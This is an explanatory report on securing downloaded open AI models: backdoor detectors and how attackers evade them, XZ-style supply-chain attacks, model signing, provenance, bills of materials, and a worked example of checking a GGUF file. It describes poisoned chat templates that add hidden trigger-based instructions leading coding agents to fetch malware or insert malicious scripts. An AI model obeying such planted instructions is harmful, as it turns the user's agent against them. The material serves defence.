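Haselhorst and colleagues built a detector that works without leaked examples. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the normal behavior but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for prompts where the two still differ.

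One test model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On prompts with this trigger, the disagreement was about 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On related prompts that did not activate the backdoor, it was still nearly four standard deviations above that average. The second result is more useful because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can still see that something about Harry Potter deserves attention.

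The method was less successful with a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor. It scored 0.40, compared with 0.78 for the Harry Potter model, on a scale where 1 means that every relevant group of prompts is at the top of the list. A random order would have scored about 0.17 and 0.18, respectively. Few prompts naturally resemble an arbitrary trigger string, so a tester is unlikely to come across one by chance. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but a company's collection might not.

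If a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known base model, a company can compare the two models' weights directly. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with five backdoors in a Qwen model. Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the main ways the difference affects the model's internal calculations. It then translates each one into a ranked list of words. If the backdoor makes the model write about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

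In 11 of 12 tests, at least one word connected with the backdoor was among the first ten listed. Some of the tested versions had been trained to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent, which defeated methods that compare only the models' outputs or activations on ordinary text. The researchers describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because they knew which words to look for. A company would have to read the lists and judge whether a word such as "whale" was suspicious.

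An attacker can also evade the weight comparison. One way is to reorder the network's internal units, along with the weights that connect them, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes almost every number look different. Another is to train only the parts of the network that this method can't translate into words. Comparing outputs or activations still exposed the backdoor in both cases, but no single method resisted every evasion. The reordering would also look suspicious by itself, because an ordinary fine-tune wouldn't normally change nearly everything.

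Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a model built on it reveals only what changed after the base model's release. If the backdoor was already in the base model, perhaps because its training data included 250 poisoned documents from the web, both sets of weights contain it and the difference could show no trace of it.

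## Signing, provenance and bills of materials for models

A company can sometimes check who made a model file, what they made it from and whether anyone has changed it since, even though nobody can reliably find a backdoor by inspecting the model's weights. Software developers have worked on such checks for years, and the XZ Utils attack of 2024 shows that a signature alone doesn't prove that a file is safe.

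XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools found in most Linux systems. Anyone could read the code in its public repository, but Linux distributions usually built their packages from archives that the maintainers released separately. The archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a line of build code that was not in the repository.

That line started a hidden script, as Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The script extracted malicious code from two files in the public repository that looked like test data, and built it into the XZ library. On several Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly, and the malicious code took over part of the login check. The script acted only when someone built a Debian or RPM package for 64-bit Linux, so a developer who compiled XZ normally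 would have got a clean copy.

Freund found the attack by accident, after noticing that logins were using too much processor time and that a tool that checks how programs use memory was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The two versions had not yet spread widely among Linux distributions, and most that had adopted them had done so only in pre-release systems.

A valid signature on the archive would not have helped. Liguori (2024) concluded in a reply on the same mailing list that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key.

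Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line. But release archives often contain generated build files that the repository lacks, so one more difference was easy to overlook. A stronger practice is to have an automated service build the archive from the public repository and sign a record of the build. The attacker would then have had to put the line in the repository, where other people could read it, although nobody had questioned the fake test files already there.

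Another defense is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same bytes for anyone who repeats it. According to Liu and Tsai, Debian has achieved this for over 96% of the packages in one of its releases. However, matching bytes don't show that the source was safe. Someone who rebuilt XZ from the altered archive could have reproduced the backdoor exactly and taken the match as a good sign.

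### How to sign a model package

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for model signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. Suppose a package contains config.json, a tokenizer, chat_template.jinja and two safetensors files:

1. The developer's signing program calculates a hash of each of the five files.
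2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model files themselves don't change.
4. The company that downloads the package checks the signature with the matching public key. This shows that the manifest is the one the developer signed.
5. The company calculates the hashes of its own five files and compares them with the manifest. It loads the model only if they all match.

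If someone adds a sentence to chat_template.jinja, the hash of that file no longer matches. Changing the manifest to fit would invalidate the signature.

Ordinary software uses similar methods, but a model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that hashing each file separately lets a computer process many files at once. Users can also check only the files they need, such as the safetensors version of the weights but not the pickle version.

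This flexibility is safe only if the company checks every file its software might open. An attacker could leave the five signed files unchanged and add a sixth, such as a Python file. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject packages containing files that the manifest doesn't list, and a company should do the same.

Some developers sign only the weights, which *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes as common. It also notes that people often change templates and settings after signing. The attack it studies works under those conditions, but fails if the developer signs the whole package and the user verifies the signature when running the model. A signature on a GGUF file covers the template inside it.

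CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after creating it, because an insider could change it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the model after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check would detect changes made to the files on the company's own storage.

### Signing with a login instead of a key

If a developer keeps one private key for years, anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids the need for a long-lived key by tying each signature to an online identity. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore's main parts as a login system, digital signatures and a public log.

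The signer logs in with an account, such as a work email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The signing program signs the manifest and discards the key, and Sigstore records the event in the log. The log shows that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid, so people can still verify the signature years later.

Anyone can read the log, and nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. IBM, for example, could check it for signatures under its own address that it didn't make. The log wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over the account from signing a model, but it would keep a record of the signature.

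To verify a model, the company has to say whose signature it expects. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the verification program takes both an identity and the login provider that vouches for it. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the identity for its Granite models as granite.preview@ibm.com.

The company should get this identity from a source it already trusts, such as the developer's website. The account that copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter page could have signed its files with its own address and printed that address in the instructions. Every visitor who followed those instructions would have seen the verification succeed.

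Adoption of model signing is strongest where one company controls both the models and the site that distributes them. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA marks them with a badge and lets users list the signed versions from the command line. IBM still describes signing as experimental.

Google has tested signing models automatically when they are uploaded to Kaggle, its data-science site, according to OpenSSF. This would spread signing quickly because publishers would have nothing new to learn. It would also sign malicious uploads, so users would have to understand that a signature is not an endorsement.

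### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that whoever controlled a certain key or account approved exactly these files. Signing a malicious model is no harder than signing a safe one. Mir2k could have signed its two models when it uploaded them and again after it added the harmful templates. If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into the weights and then signs the model, the backdoored files will pass signature verification.

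CoSAI treats each signature as a claim by a named party. The company using the model decides which parties to trust, and stops trusting any whose claims turn out to be false. This works well for signers with a lot to lose, such as NVIDIA or IBM, but badly for a new account that its owner will soon abandon.

Signing eliminates the risk that a hub might alter a model only for users who insist on a signature, although CoSAI says the risk was "completely eliminated". A hub, or someone who had broken into it, could change a file and delete the separate signature file, and the package would then look like any other unsigned one.

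Signing works best against changes made after the developer has finished the model. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model if they verify it at every step, assuming nobody compromised the training systems. A company that wants to know what happened before signing needs a different kind of evidence.

### Build provenance and SLSA

Provenance is a record of who made a file, from what inputs and by what process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for judging how far to trust such a record. Its *Build* page defines four levels.

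| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Honest mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Changes during the build |

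At level 1, the XZ attacker could have written a false record. At level 2, a build service would have generated the record and listed the source code it used. An archive the attacker prepared by hand would have had no such record, so distributions that required one would have refused it.

SLSA Build Level 2 still allows some attacks on the build itself, which may be easy to carry out, according to the specification. At Level 3, an attacker has to find a serious flaw in the build service. Neither level shows whether the source code is safe. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code, which cover the history of changes and the controls on them.

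npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, already accept signed records that link a package to the service that published it. Models are further behind. In September 2025, the OpenSSF signing tool could show who had signed a model, and CoSAI described support for provenance records as a future feature.

A provenance record would be especially useful for quantized models. A hosted service could download the developer's signed weights, convert them with a named release of llama.cpp, and sign a record of the weights and release it used. Users would then have to trust the service, but not the volunteer who requested the conversion. Hugging Face already offers a web service that converts models, so it wouldn't have to build one from scratch.

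Such a record would need more detail than the standard requires. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA's format allows but does not require a record to include the calibration data and the build settings, both of which can change a quantized file.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a problem. When the Transformers flaw CVE-2026-4372 became public, a company with complete lists could have searched them for systems with both a vulnerable version and the kernels package, instead of having to inspect its machines one by one.

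*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets out what a list of software components should contain. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in July 2026 with partners in more than a dozen countries. It names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. New requirements include a hash of each component and a signature by the list's author.

The guidance lets authors leave out files that aren't code, though they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. This suits model packages poorly because many developers think of a chat template as configuration, so they could omit it and still follow the guidance.

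The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published separate guidance for AI in May. The group asks for each model's name, version, producer, license and hash, and for its lineage, meaning the earlier models that the producer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. It also asks where the training data came from and what software the system needs. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

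The G7 document doesn't mention chat templates. It also leaves open which files the model hash should cover, giving "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts" as examples. If the template is in a separate file, a producer could satisfy the guidance by hashing only the weights. Someone could then change the template, and the hash in the bill of materials would still match.

The lineage entry in a bill of materials could help users of quantized models, because it should name the original model. But the producer writes the entry, just as a volunteer fills in the author fields of a GGUF file. A valid signature on the bill of materials shows who made the entry, but the entry can still be false.

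The G7 guidance is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says following the guidance could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets a firmer requirement. CISA says it obliges manufacturers of digital products to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. The Act was due to apply in full from December 2027. It would cover a company that sells a product containing a model, but probably not a volunteer who shares a free converted model.

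Use of these lists for AI still seems to be at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that discussion is growing rapidly among security specialists, standards bodies and governments, and examines how to get producers to supply the lists and customers to ask for them. The G7 group warns that a list does little for security unless a company connects it to tools that search for known vulnerabilities. Even then, the tools can find only problems that someone has already reported.

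### Checking a quantized copy of a signed model

A company has a model developer's signed 16-bit weights and a volunteer's 4-bit GGUF file. The developer's signature doesn't cover the GGUF file. The volunteer could sign the new file, but this would show only that it came from the volunteer. To connect the two files, the company has to repeat the conversion:

1. It verifies the developer's signature on the original weights.
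2. It reads the volunteer's record of the llama.cpp release, the settings and any other inputs.
3. It builds the same release and runs the same conversion.
4. It compares the hashes of the two results.

If the company's converted weights match the volunteer's, the volunteer's are a faithful conversion of the signed ones. If they don't, either someone has tampered with the file or the two conversions differed in some harmless way, and the company can't tell which.

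Liu and Tsai tried this with files from one publisher who discloses more than most. The publisher named the llama.cpp release on the model pages and provided the full-precision models and other inputs. The table shows how many tensors matched in each 4-bit file on a standard PC processor, first with only the information on the page and then with one missing detail added.

| Model | Page information only | With each tensor's precision added |
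|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Granite 4.2, 3 billion | 263 of 363 | 363 of 363 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 170 of 339 | Already correct; still 170 |

The page did not list which tensors the publisher had stored at higher precision. It labeled each file "Q4_K_M," the name of a standard recipe, but the publisher had changed that recipe for some models. The GGUF file lists the precision of every tensor, so anyone repeating the conversion can copy the settings from it.

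Rounding can also make the same conversion give different results on different processors. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it combines the steps and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Only some compilers combine the steps, and only where the processor allows it. The conversion program compares many possible scales for each block of weights, so a tiny difference can make it choose another scale and store different codes.

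In Liu and Tsai's tests, llama.cpp's default settings produced different files on an Apple computer and a Linux PC for three of four formats. A compiler setting that stops calculation steps from being combined made the files from the two machines identical in all four formats. It had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they checked. In July 2026, a developer proposed making this setting the default, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

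**Calibration data.** Before converting a model, many publishers run it on sample text to find which weights matter most, so that the conversion program can preserve those more accurately. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text, none of the 186 sets of results matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new results changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to share the original calibration file and include its hash in the record.

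The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 file came from an older release of llama.cpp that was compiled differently depending on the processor of the computer that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and settings but never reproduced the file. The publisher had probably done nothing wrong, but nobody can now show this by repeating the conversion.

These obstacles are fairly easy to remove for new files. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of all the inputs, including the calibration file and compiler settings. Independent groups would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log. The tool ggufpacker already records the inputs and repeats conversions on different machines.

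A company that can repeat the conversion may not need the volunteer's file, since it has just made its own. The main benefit is for users who lack the time or hardware to repeat the conversion themselves, because one independent group can check a popular file for thousands of them.

Checking only a random sample would be cheaper but much weaker. A seven-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of weights. If an attacker has changed m of N blocks and the checker tests k at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

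P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

The checker would have to test about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks, and 95% of the model to have the same chance if only one block were altered.

Even a perfect match covers only the weights. Liu and Tsai compared the tensors rather than the whole file, partly because the conversion program writes the calibration file's path on the user's disk into the metadata. They copied the chat template from the published file, so their comparison would not have detected a malicious one. A company has to compare the template with the developer's separately. Repeating the conversion also can't expose the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which a normal conversion activates a backdoor already in the original weights.

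### When someone else takes over a publisher's name

Many programs identify a model only by publisher and model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a Unit 42 report, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) give the made-up example DentalAI/toothfAIry. They found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name again. The new owner could then upload a malicious model under the old model's name, and programs that still used that name would download the malicious model.

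Users would sometimes have a warning, because the model would be unavailable until the attacker replaced it. This gap would not occur if the publisher had first moved its models to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect.

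Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed some models as verified even though their publishers' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code gave them access to the environment that ran the model. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

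The researchers also found reusable model names in thousands of open-source projects. Some of the names were in default settings, which a user might never see. Google began scanning daily for abandoned models after receiving the report in February 2025, and now blocks their deployment. In September 2025 the researchers said the underlying problem remained.

Naming an exact revision prevents this substitution. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, and Git gives every saved version a long identifier calculated from its files and history. An attacker who copies the publisher's and model's names still can't realistically create different files with the same identifier. A program that requests the old identifier would get an error instead of the attacker's model. The program has to use the full identifier, because a label such as "main" or "v1.0" can point to different files later.

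The error is inconvenient if the original has disappeared, so Saraf and Balassiano also advise companies to keep their own copies of important models after checking them. They recommend searching code for references to abandoned names, including in comments and examples that someone might copy.

Checking the signature would also reveal a change of owner, because the new owner couldn't sign with the old publisher's identity. But if that identity is an email address, someone else may be able to take it over, as with an account name. If a small company closes and its web domain expires, another person can register the domain, recreate the address and sign models with it. Requesting an exact revision is safer for a model that a company has already reviewed, while a signature is more useful for recognizing the developer's next release.

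### If the recorded process is itself compromised

A signed record can be accurate and still describe a process that an attacker controls. Ken Thompson made this argument in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984), a lecture about compilers, which turn readable source code into programs a computer can run.

Thompson described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program whenever it compiled that program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then restore the original source code. Every later compiler built from it would still add the password, and reading the source code would not reveal this. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves.

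A volunteer who quantizes a model could likewise record the llama.cpp release and compiler settings honestly while using a compromised compiler that altered certain weights. Anyone who repeated the conversion with the same compiler would get the same hash, so the match would give false reassurance.

David Wheeler's reply, set out in full in a 2009 dissertation, was to use a second compiler from an unrelated source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this final version should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source, so a difference is a reason to suspect tampering. An attacker could escape detection only by compromising both compilers in matching ways.

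Liu and Tsai's experiment provides a similar check, although they designed it for another purpose. They built llama.cpp with one compiler on an Apple computer and a different one on a Linux PC, and with the right setting the two versions produced identical files. A hidden change in only one of the compilers would probably have made the files differ. The experiment would not have detected malicious code in llama.cpp's own source, because both versions were built from it. People can read that source, but they may still miss malicious code, as they did with XZ's fake test files.

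Developers can also reduce the number of programs that people have to trust. The developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, can build their software from source starting with a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand. They still have to trust the hardware and operating system that run the build.

None of these replies proves that a process has not been tampered with, but each gives an attacker more to compromise. Liu and Tsai note that one honest group is enough to expose a false conversion if the correct result is unique. The groups need to use different compilers and computers, because ten groups with the same compromised tools provide no more evidence than one.

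This approach works for quantization because quantizing a model again takes little computation. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, and a second run would rarely produce identical weights, so users have to rely on the developer's record of the training. Even an accurate record of the program and data would not reveal the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers.

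## Checking a downloaded model before deployment: a worked example

A company wants to run an open model with eight billion parameters in a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. The developer publishes only 16-bit weights, so the company looks for a 4-bit GGUF version. KIberblick advises starting from the link on the developer's website and using an official GGUF file if there is one. There isn't, so the company chooses a volunteer's file on Hugging Face. The volunteer hasn't signed the file or recorded how they made it.

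The cheapest checks come first, and the company doesn't load the model until it has inspected the package.

### List the files

The repository contains a README, a config.json and three GGUF files at different levels of compression, of which llama.cpp needs only one. A Python script or a Windows batch file would be a reason to stop, because a GGUF model of a standard design needs neither. One of the repositories that HiddenLayer linked to the fake Privacy Filter had "gguf" in its name but contained a script that downloaded malware.

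The sizes should also make sense. Eight billion weights at about 4.5 bits each take up 4.5 gigabytes, so a file of a few kilobytes can't be the model.

This check takes a minute or two. It catches visible scripts and missing weights, but nothing hidden inside the GGUF file. The company then downloads only the file it needs, to avoid any other danger in the repository, and records the commit and the file's hash.

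### Read the header without loading the model

A small program can read the metadata and the tensor table as plain data, without running the template or loading any weights. Ecosyste.ms describes searching for dangerous templates by requesting only the relevant bytes at the start of each GGUF file, which keeps the amount of data to download small even for thousands of models.

The company should read the header of the file it downloaded, because the hub's page may show a different template. Besides the main chat template, it should read any system prompts, tool-use instructions and response prefixes. Hodgkinson lists these among the text that a GGUF file can contain, and any of them could hold a hidden instruction.

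The header also gives the model's design and number of layers. Someone who downloaded timdedid's "qwen3.8" model could have seen from these that it was a small Qwen3 model.

Even reading a header carries some risk. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a flaw in llama.cpp's code for reading GGUF files. A number the code calculated could become too large for its reserved space and wrap around to a wrong value. The program could then read or write memory outside the area it had set aside, which sometimes lets an attacker run code. llama.cpp's developers have fixed this flaw, but the company should still inspect strangers' files with up-to-date software on an isolated machine.

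### Compare the file's length with its contents

The tensor table shows where the model should end. The company finds the tensor that reaches furthest into the file, which may not be the last one in the table, and calculates its size:

1. The weights section starts at byte 6,000,000.
2. The furthest tensor starts 4,900,000,000 bytes into that section.
3. It has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. Its 4-bit format stores each block of 256 weights in 144 bytes, so the tensor takes up 65,536 × 144 = 9,437,184 bytes.
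4. The model therefore ends at byte 6,000,000 + 4,900,000,000 + 9,437,184 = 4,915,437,184.

If the file has exactly that many bytes, or a few more for padding, it passes. If it has 4,918,437,184 bytes, the last three million aren't part of the model, and the company should reject the file.

The calculation takes less than a second, and a legitimate file should almost never fail it. It would have caught both Mir2k files on the day they appeared, but it misses anything stored elsewhere. Düzgün identifies four places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden. Attackers have used two of them, the chat template and the end of the file, and Düzgün has used the other two in a laboratory. The company can extend the check to find large gaps between tensors, but not to find data hidden in the weights.

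### Compare the template with the developer's

Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the main chat template from two GGUF files and calculates a hash of each. If the hashes match, the templates are identical. If they differ, the tool shows the added and removed lines and scores how similar the two templates are. It also returns separate exit codes for a match, a mismatch and an error, so an automated system can block a model until someone has looked at it.

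The developer in this example has no GGUF file, so the company copies the template from the developer's own repository and uses an ordinary text comparison instead. The volunteer's template has 126 lines, six more than the developer's. The extra lines check whether the user's message contains "production ready" and, if so, add a system message. The reviewer sees them immediately, without having to guess the trigger. A high similarity score would not show that the template is safe, because six lines are enough for an attack.

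The company can also run both templates on the same conversations and compare the finished prompts. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that does this with ten sample conversations, some involving tools. It ignores harmless layout changes and is good at finding templates that would break an agent's tool calls. But it would miss the six lines above unless one of the conversations contained the trigger. The company should therefore compare the templates' text to look for tampering and the finished prompts to look for faults.

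If the company can't explain a difference, it can avoid the volunteer's template. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the engine a reviewed template in a separate file, which llama.cpp then uses instead of the one in the GGUF file. This would have removed the harmful instructions in all five November models, even if nobody had noticed them.

The company should test the replacement, since the volunteer may have changed the original to work around a bug in the engine. It should also check which template the engine uses. When someone imports a GGUF file, Ollama normally compares the file's template with 37 known ones and, if one is close enough, substitutes its own version.

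### When a difference is legitimate

Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparing templates with their originals can work on a large scale, because organizations often add their own system prompts or safety rules, and the comparison would flag all of these changes.

In a September 2026 survey published on PyPI, ggufdoctor's developer examined 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two from each publisher. The tool could compare 185 of them with their source models, and 26 of those (14.1%) produced a different prompt for at least one conversation. Most of the differences affected tool calls. One was in Qwen's own GGUF release of a Qwen2.5 model, so even an official file can fail the comparison.

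This objection is serious for a hub but not for this company. If the company considers 20 models a year, about three would produce different prompts. A text comparison would flag more because it also picks up changes in layout. Even if it flagged all 20, reading the templates at ten minutes each would take less than three and a half hours. The company can record the hash of any custom template it approves, so it never has to review the same text twice.

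A template is harder to check when the original is missing. Of the 215 repositories that the survey couldn't compare, 71 named no base model and 59 named one that was no longer on the hub. Another 23 had a base model behind a license agreement, which a company could accept, and 21 had a base model without a template. When there is no original to compare the template with, the company has to read all of it or choose another model.

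### What pattern scanners add

Fogel and colleagues also propose a scanner that works without an original to compare against. It would look for a template that goes through the messages, checks the user's text for a particular phrase and adds a system instruction if it finds one. Legitimate templates do each of these things separately. The combination becomes suspicious when the added text also claims special authority, contains a web address or tells the model to keep something secret. They say this scanner would have flagged both of their poisoned files, but they don't report how many harmless templates would also match its rules.

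c4nary, the open-source checker behind the audit of 192,032 repositories, applies similar rules. It breaks a template into its logical parts without running it, then looks for instructions that depend on what the user wrote. The developer reviewed the 28 repositories that set off its strongest alarm and, according to PyPI, found no false alarms. Its weaker warnings once appeared for 35% of models, but the developer reduced this to 0.29%. On the 137,698 templates in the audit, that would be the difference between about 48,000 warnings and 400.

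The tool is probably less accurate than these figures indicate, because the developer changed its rules to remove false alarms found on real models. New templates may cause other false alarms. The number of malicious templates the tool missed is also unknown, because someone would have to read the templates it passed to find out.

An attacker can phrase an instruction so that it contains none of the expressions a scanner looks for, and c4nary's developer acknowledges that the tool can't catch this. Fogel and colleagues' pattern also matches only templates that check the user's message, so it would have missed Mir2k's template, which added its instruction to every conversation.

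Comparing a template with the original doesn't have this weakness, because an added line shows up whether it is an obvious order or a polite suggestion. A company with a trustworthy original should therefore rely on the comparison. It should use a pattern scanner mainly when it has no original, to decide which templates to read most carefully.

Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks the template and searches for extra data without running the model. It works on local files and on Hugging Face repositories, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). 黃 explains in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that, for a model still on the hub, the tool can read just the beginning and end of the file. It can also write a clean copy of the file with the same weights.

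The clean copy is useful when someone already depends on a file, but the company in this example shouldn't use it to make a malicious download usable, because a publisher who hid a trojan may also have changed the weights, which the tool copies exactly. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar, which was two days old at the time, and recommended reading its code and running it in isolation. There are no independent figures for the tool's error rate.

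### Reject unexpected configuration fields

llama.cpp takes its settings from the GGUF file, so the company can leave config.json on the hub. But if another team wants to test or fine-tune the model with Transformers, it will need that file, and a single field in it could run code on versions with the flaw that Pluto Security found.

The company compares the volunteer's config.json with the developer's. If the developer's has 27 fields and the volunteer's has 28, the company removes the extra field or rejects the file, without needing to know what the field does.

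A setting's value matters as well as its name. c4nary checks for settings that stop the model from producing certain tokens, because an attacker could use them to block the words a refusal normally contains. A program can compare the downloaded file with the developer's version in seconds, but this won't reveal a harmful setting that was already in the developer's version.

The company can treat GGUF metadata the same way, but it will need a list of the extra fields that conversion programs normally add.

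### Load the model in isolation

The company now loads the file for the first time, in a container or virtual machine that has no passwords, keys or company files and no outgoing network connection. Pluto's demonstration program would have found no credentials to steal here and could not have sent any data out. The attack would probably have failed even earlier, because Transformers had to download the malicious kernel while loading the model.

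An engine that loads a local GGUF file doesn't need the internet, so the company should treat any attempt to connect as a warning. It should run this test outside its normal build system. Pluto points out that automated systems often load models in their routine work, and those systems tend to hold valuable credentials.

Isolation also protects against mistakes in the engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) lists another flaw in how llama.cpp reads GGUF files that affects build b5693 and earlier. A current build avoids this flaw and the one from 2025, but it can still have flaws that nobody has reported yet.

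Setting up the environment may take a few hours, but testing each later model may take only a few minutes. The test can miss code that delays its activity or detects an artificial environment. Mir2k's trojan, according to Faisal, checks for virtual machines and analysis tools before it continues. Even if the test finds nothing, the model server should therefore keep running without credentials or an outgoing connection, and accept requests only from the agent.

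### Test the behavior with tools switched on

The company connects the model to its agent in a copy of a small software project, with fake credentials, and logs every command. It gives the agent ordinary tasks, such as fixing a bug, explaining a function and preparing a web page for release. If it has the hardware, the company also runs them on the developer's 16-bit weights to tell faults in the conversion from faults in the model.

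These tests would probably have exposed both attacks from November if someone had read the log as well as the scores. Tests can also catch a broken conversion. If they check the code the model writes for security flaws, they can also catch some backdoors that quantization activates.

However many ordinary questions the company adds, they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rarer trigger. This check also takes the most time, perhaps half a day of work and computing.

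### Limit what the agent can do

The company has to assume that the earlier checks missed something. It gives the agent a copy of one project, a temporary machine and no access to production systems. The agent can download software only from approved sources and must ask before it runs a command. 黃 also advises users to turn off any setting that lets an agent act without confirmation.

With these limits, timdedid's instruction would have done little. The network rules would have blocked the download, and the developer would have seen an unexpected request to run a script. Approval works less well if the agent asks a hundred times a day and people stop reading the requests, so the company could approve routine commands in advance and have the agent ask only about the others.

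Permissions can't stop harm that looks like the agent's normal work. In Fogel and colleagues' OpenHands demonstration, the agent added a malicious script to a web page it was supposed to edit. The agent needed permission to change the page, so only a review of the finished code could have caught the script. A person should approve the agent's changes before the company uses them, and an automatic check can highlight any outside address they add.

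Adding a warning to the agent's prompt is not a substitute for checking the downloaded model. In Fogel and colleagues' tests on Mistral-8B, the only defense that clearly reduced the attack also stopped the model from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

### Repeat the checks after every update

KIberblick recommends giving everyone in a team the exact file that passed the checks, preferably from an internal store, and checking each new version. Otherwise a developer could download the model directly from the hub and get a different file. Changes to the company's own software can also make a checked file dangerous, because a new version of a library may start to use a field that was previously harmless.

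| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The GGUF file | Every check, starting with the list of files |
| The inference engine or a library | The configuration comparison, isolated loading and behavior tests; also confirm which template the engine uses |
| The agent's tools or permissions | The behavior tests and the review of what the agent can reach |

Most of this is quick to repeat. If the new file's template has the same hash as the approved one, nobody has to read it again. If the hashes differ, the comparison shows what the volunteer changed.

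### Why a hub can read templates but not weights

These checks are manageable for one model, but a hub has millions. Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389. Suppose a scanner detects all five but also gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless repositories:

0.01 × 3,273,384 ≈ 32,700 false alarms

About one alarm in 6,500 would be real. Investigating the false alarms at ten minutes each would take roughly 5,500 hours. There may be more than five malicious repositories, but even with 500, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about 65 to one. With only five, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless repository in 650,000 if half of its alarms were to be real.

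Reading the templates is easier than it sounds, because people copy them so often. The roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories that Fogel and colleagues counted contained only 3,130 distinct templates:

3,130 × 10 minutes ≈ 520 hours

One person could do this in about 13 working weeks. Long templates that handle tools may take longer, but even at half an hour each, the total would be under 1,600 hours, which is less than a year's work.

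A reviewer needs to approve each text only once, because the hub can then recognize every exact copy by its hash. On average, one approval covers more than 50 repositories. If an attacker adds a sentence to an approved template, the hash changes, so the new version goes to the reviewer however innocent the sentence looks. A legitimate custom template also goes to the reviewer, but the review takes only ten minutes, no matter how many people copy the template.

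The hub would have to keep up with new templates, and an attacker could try to overwhelm the reviewers by uploading thousands of variations. The hub could label those templates as unreviewed without blocking them. Reviewers will also make mistakes, especially with an instruction that could plausibly belong in a template.

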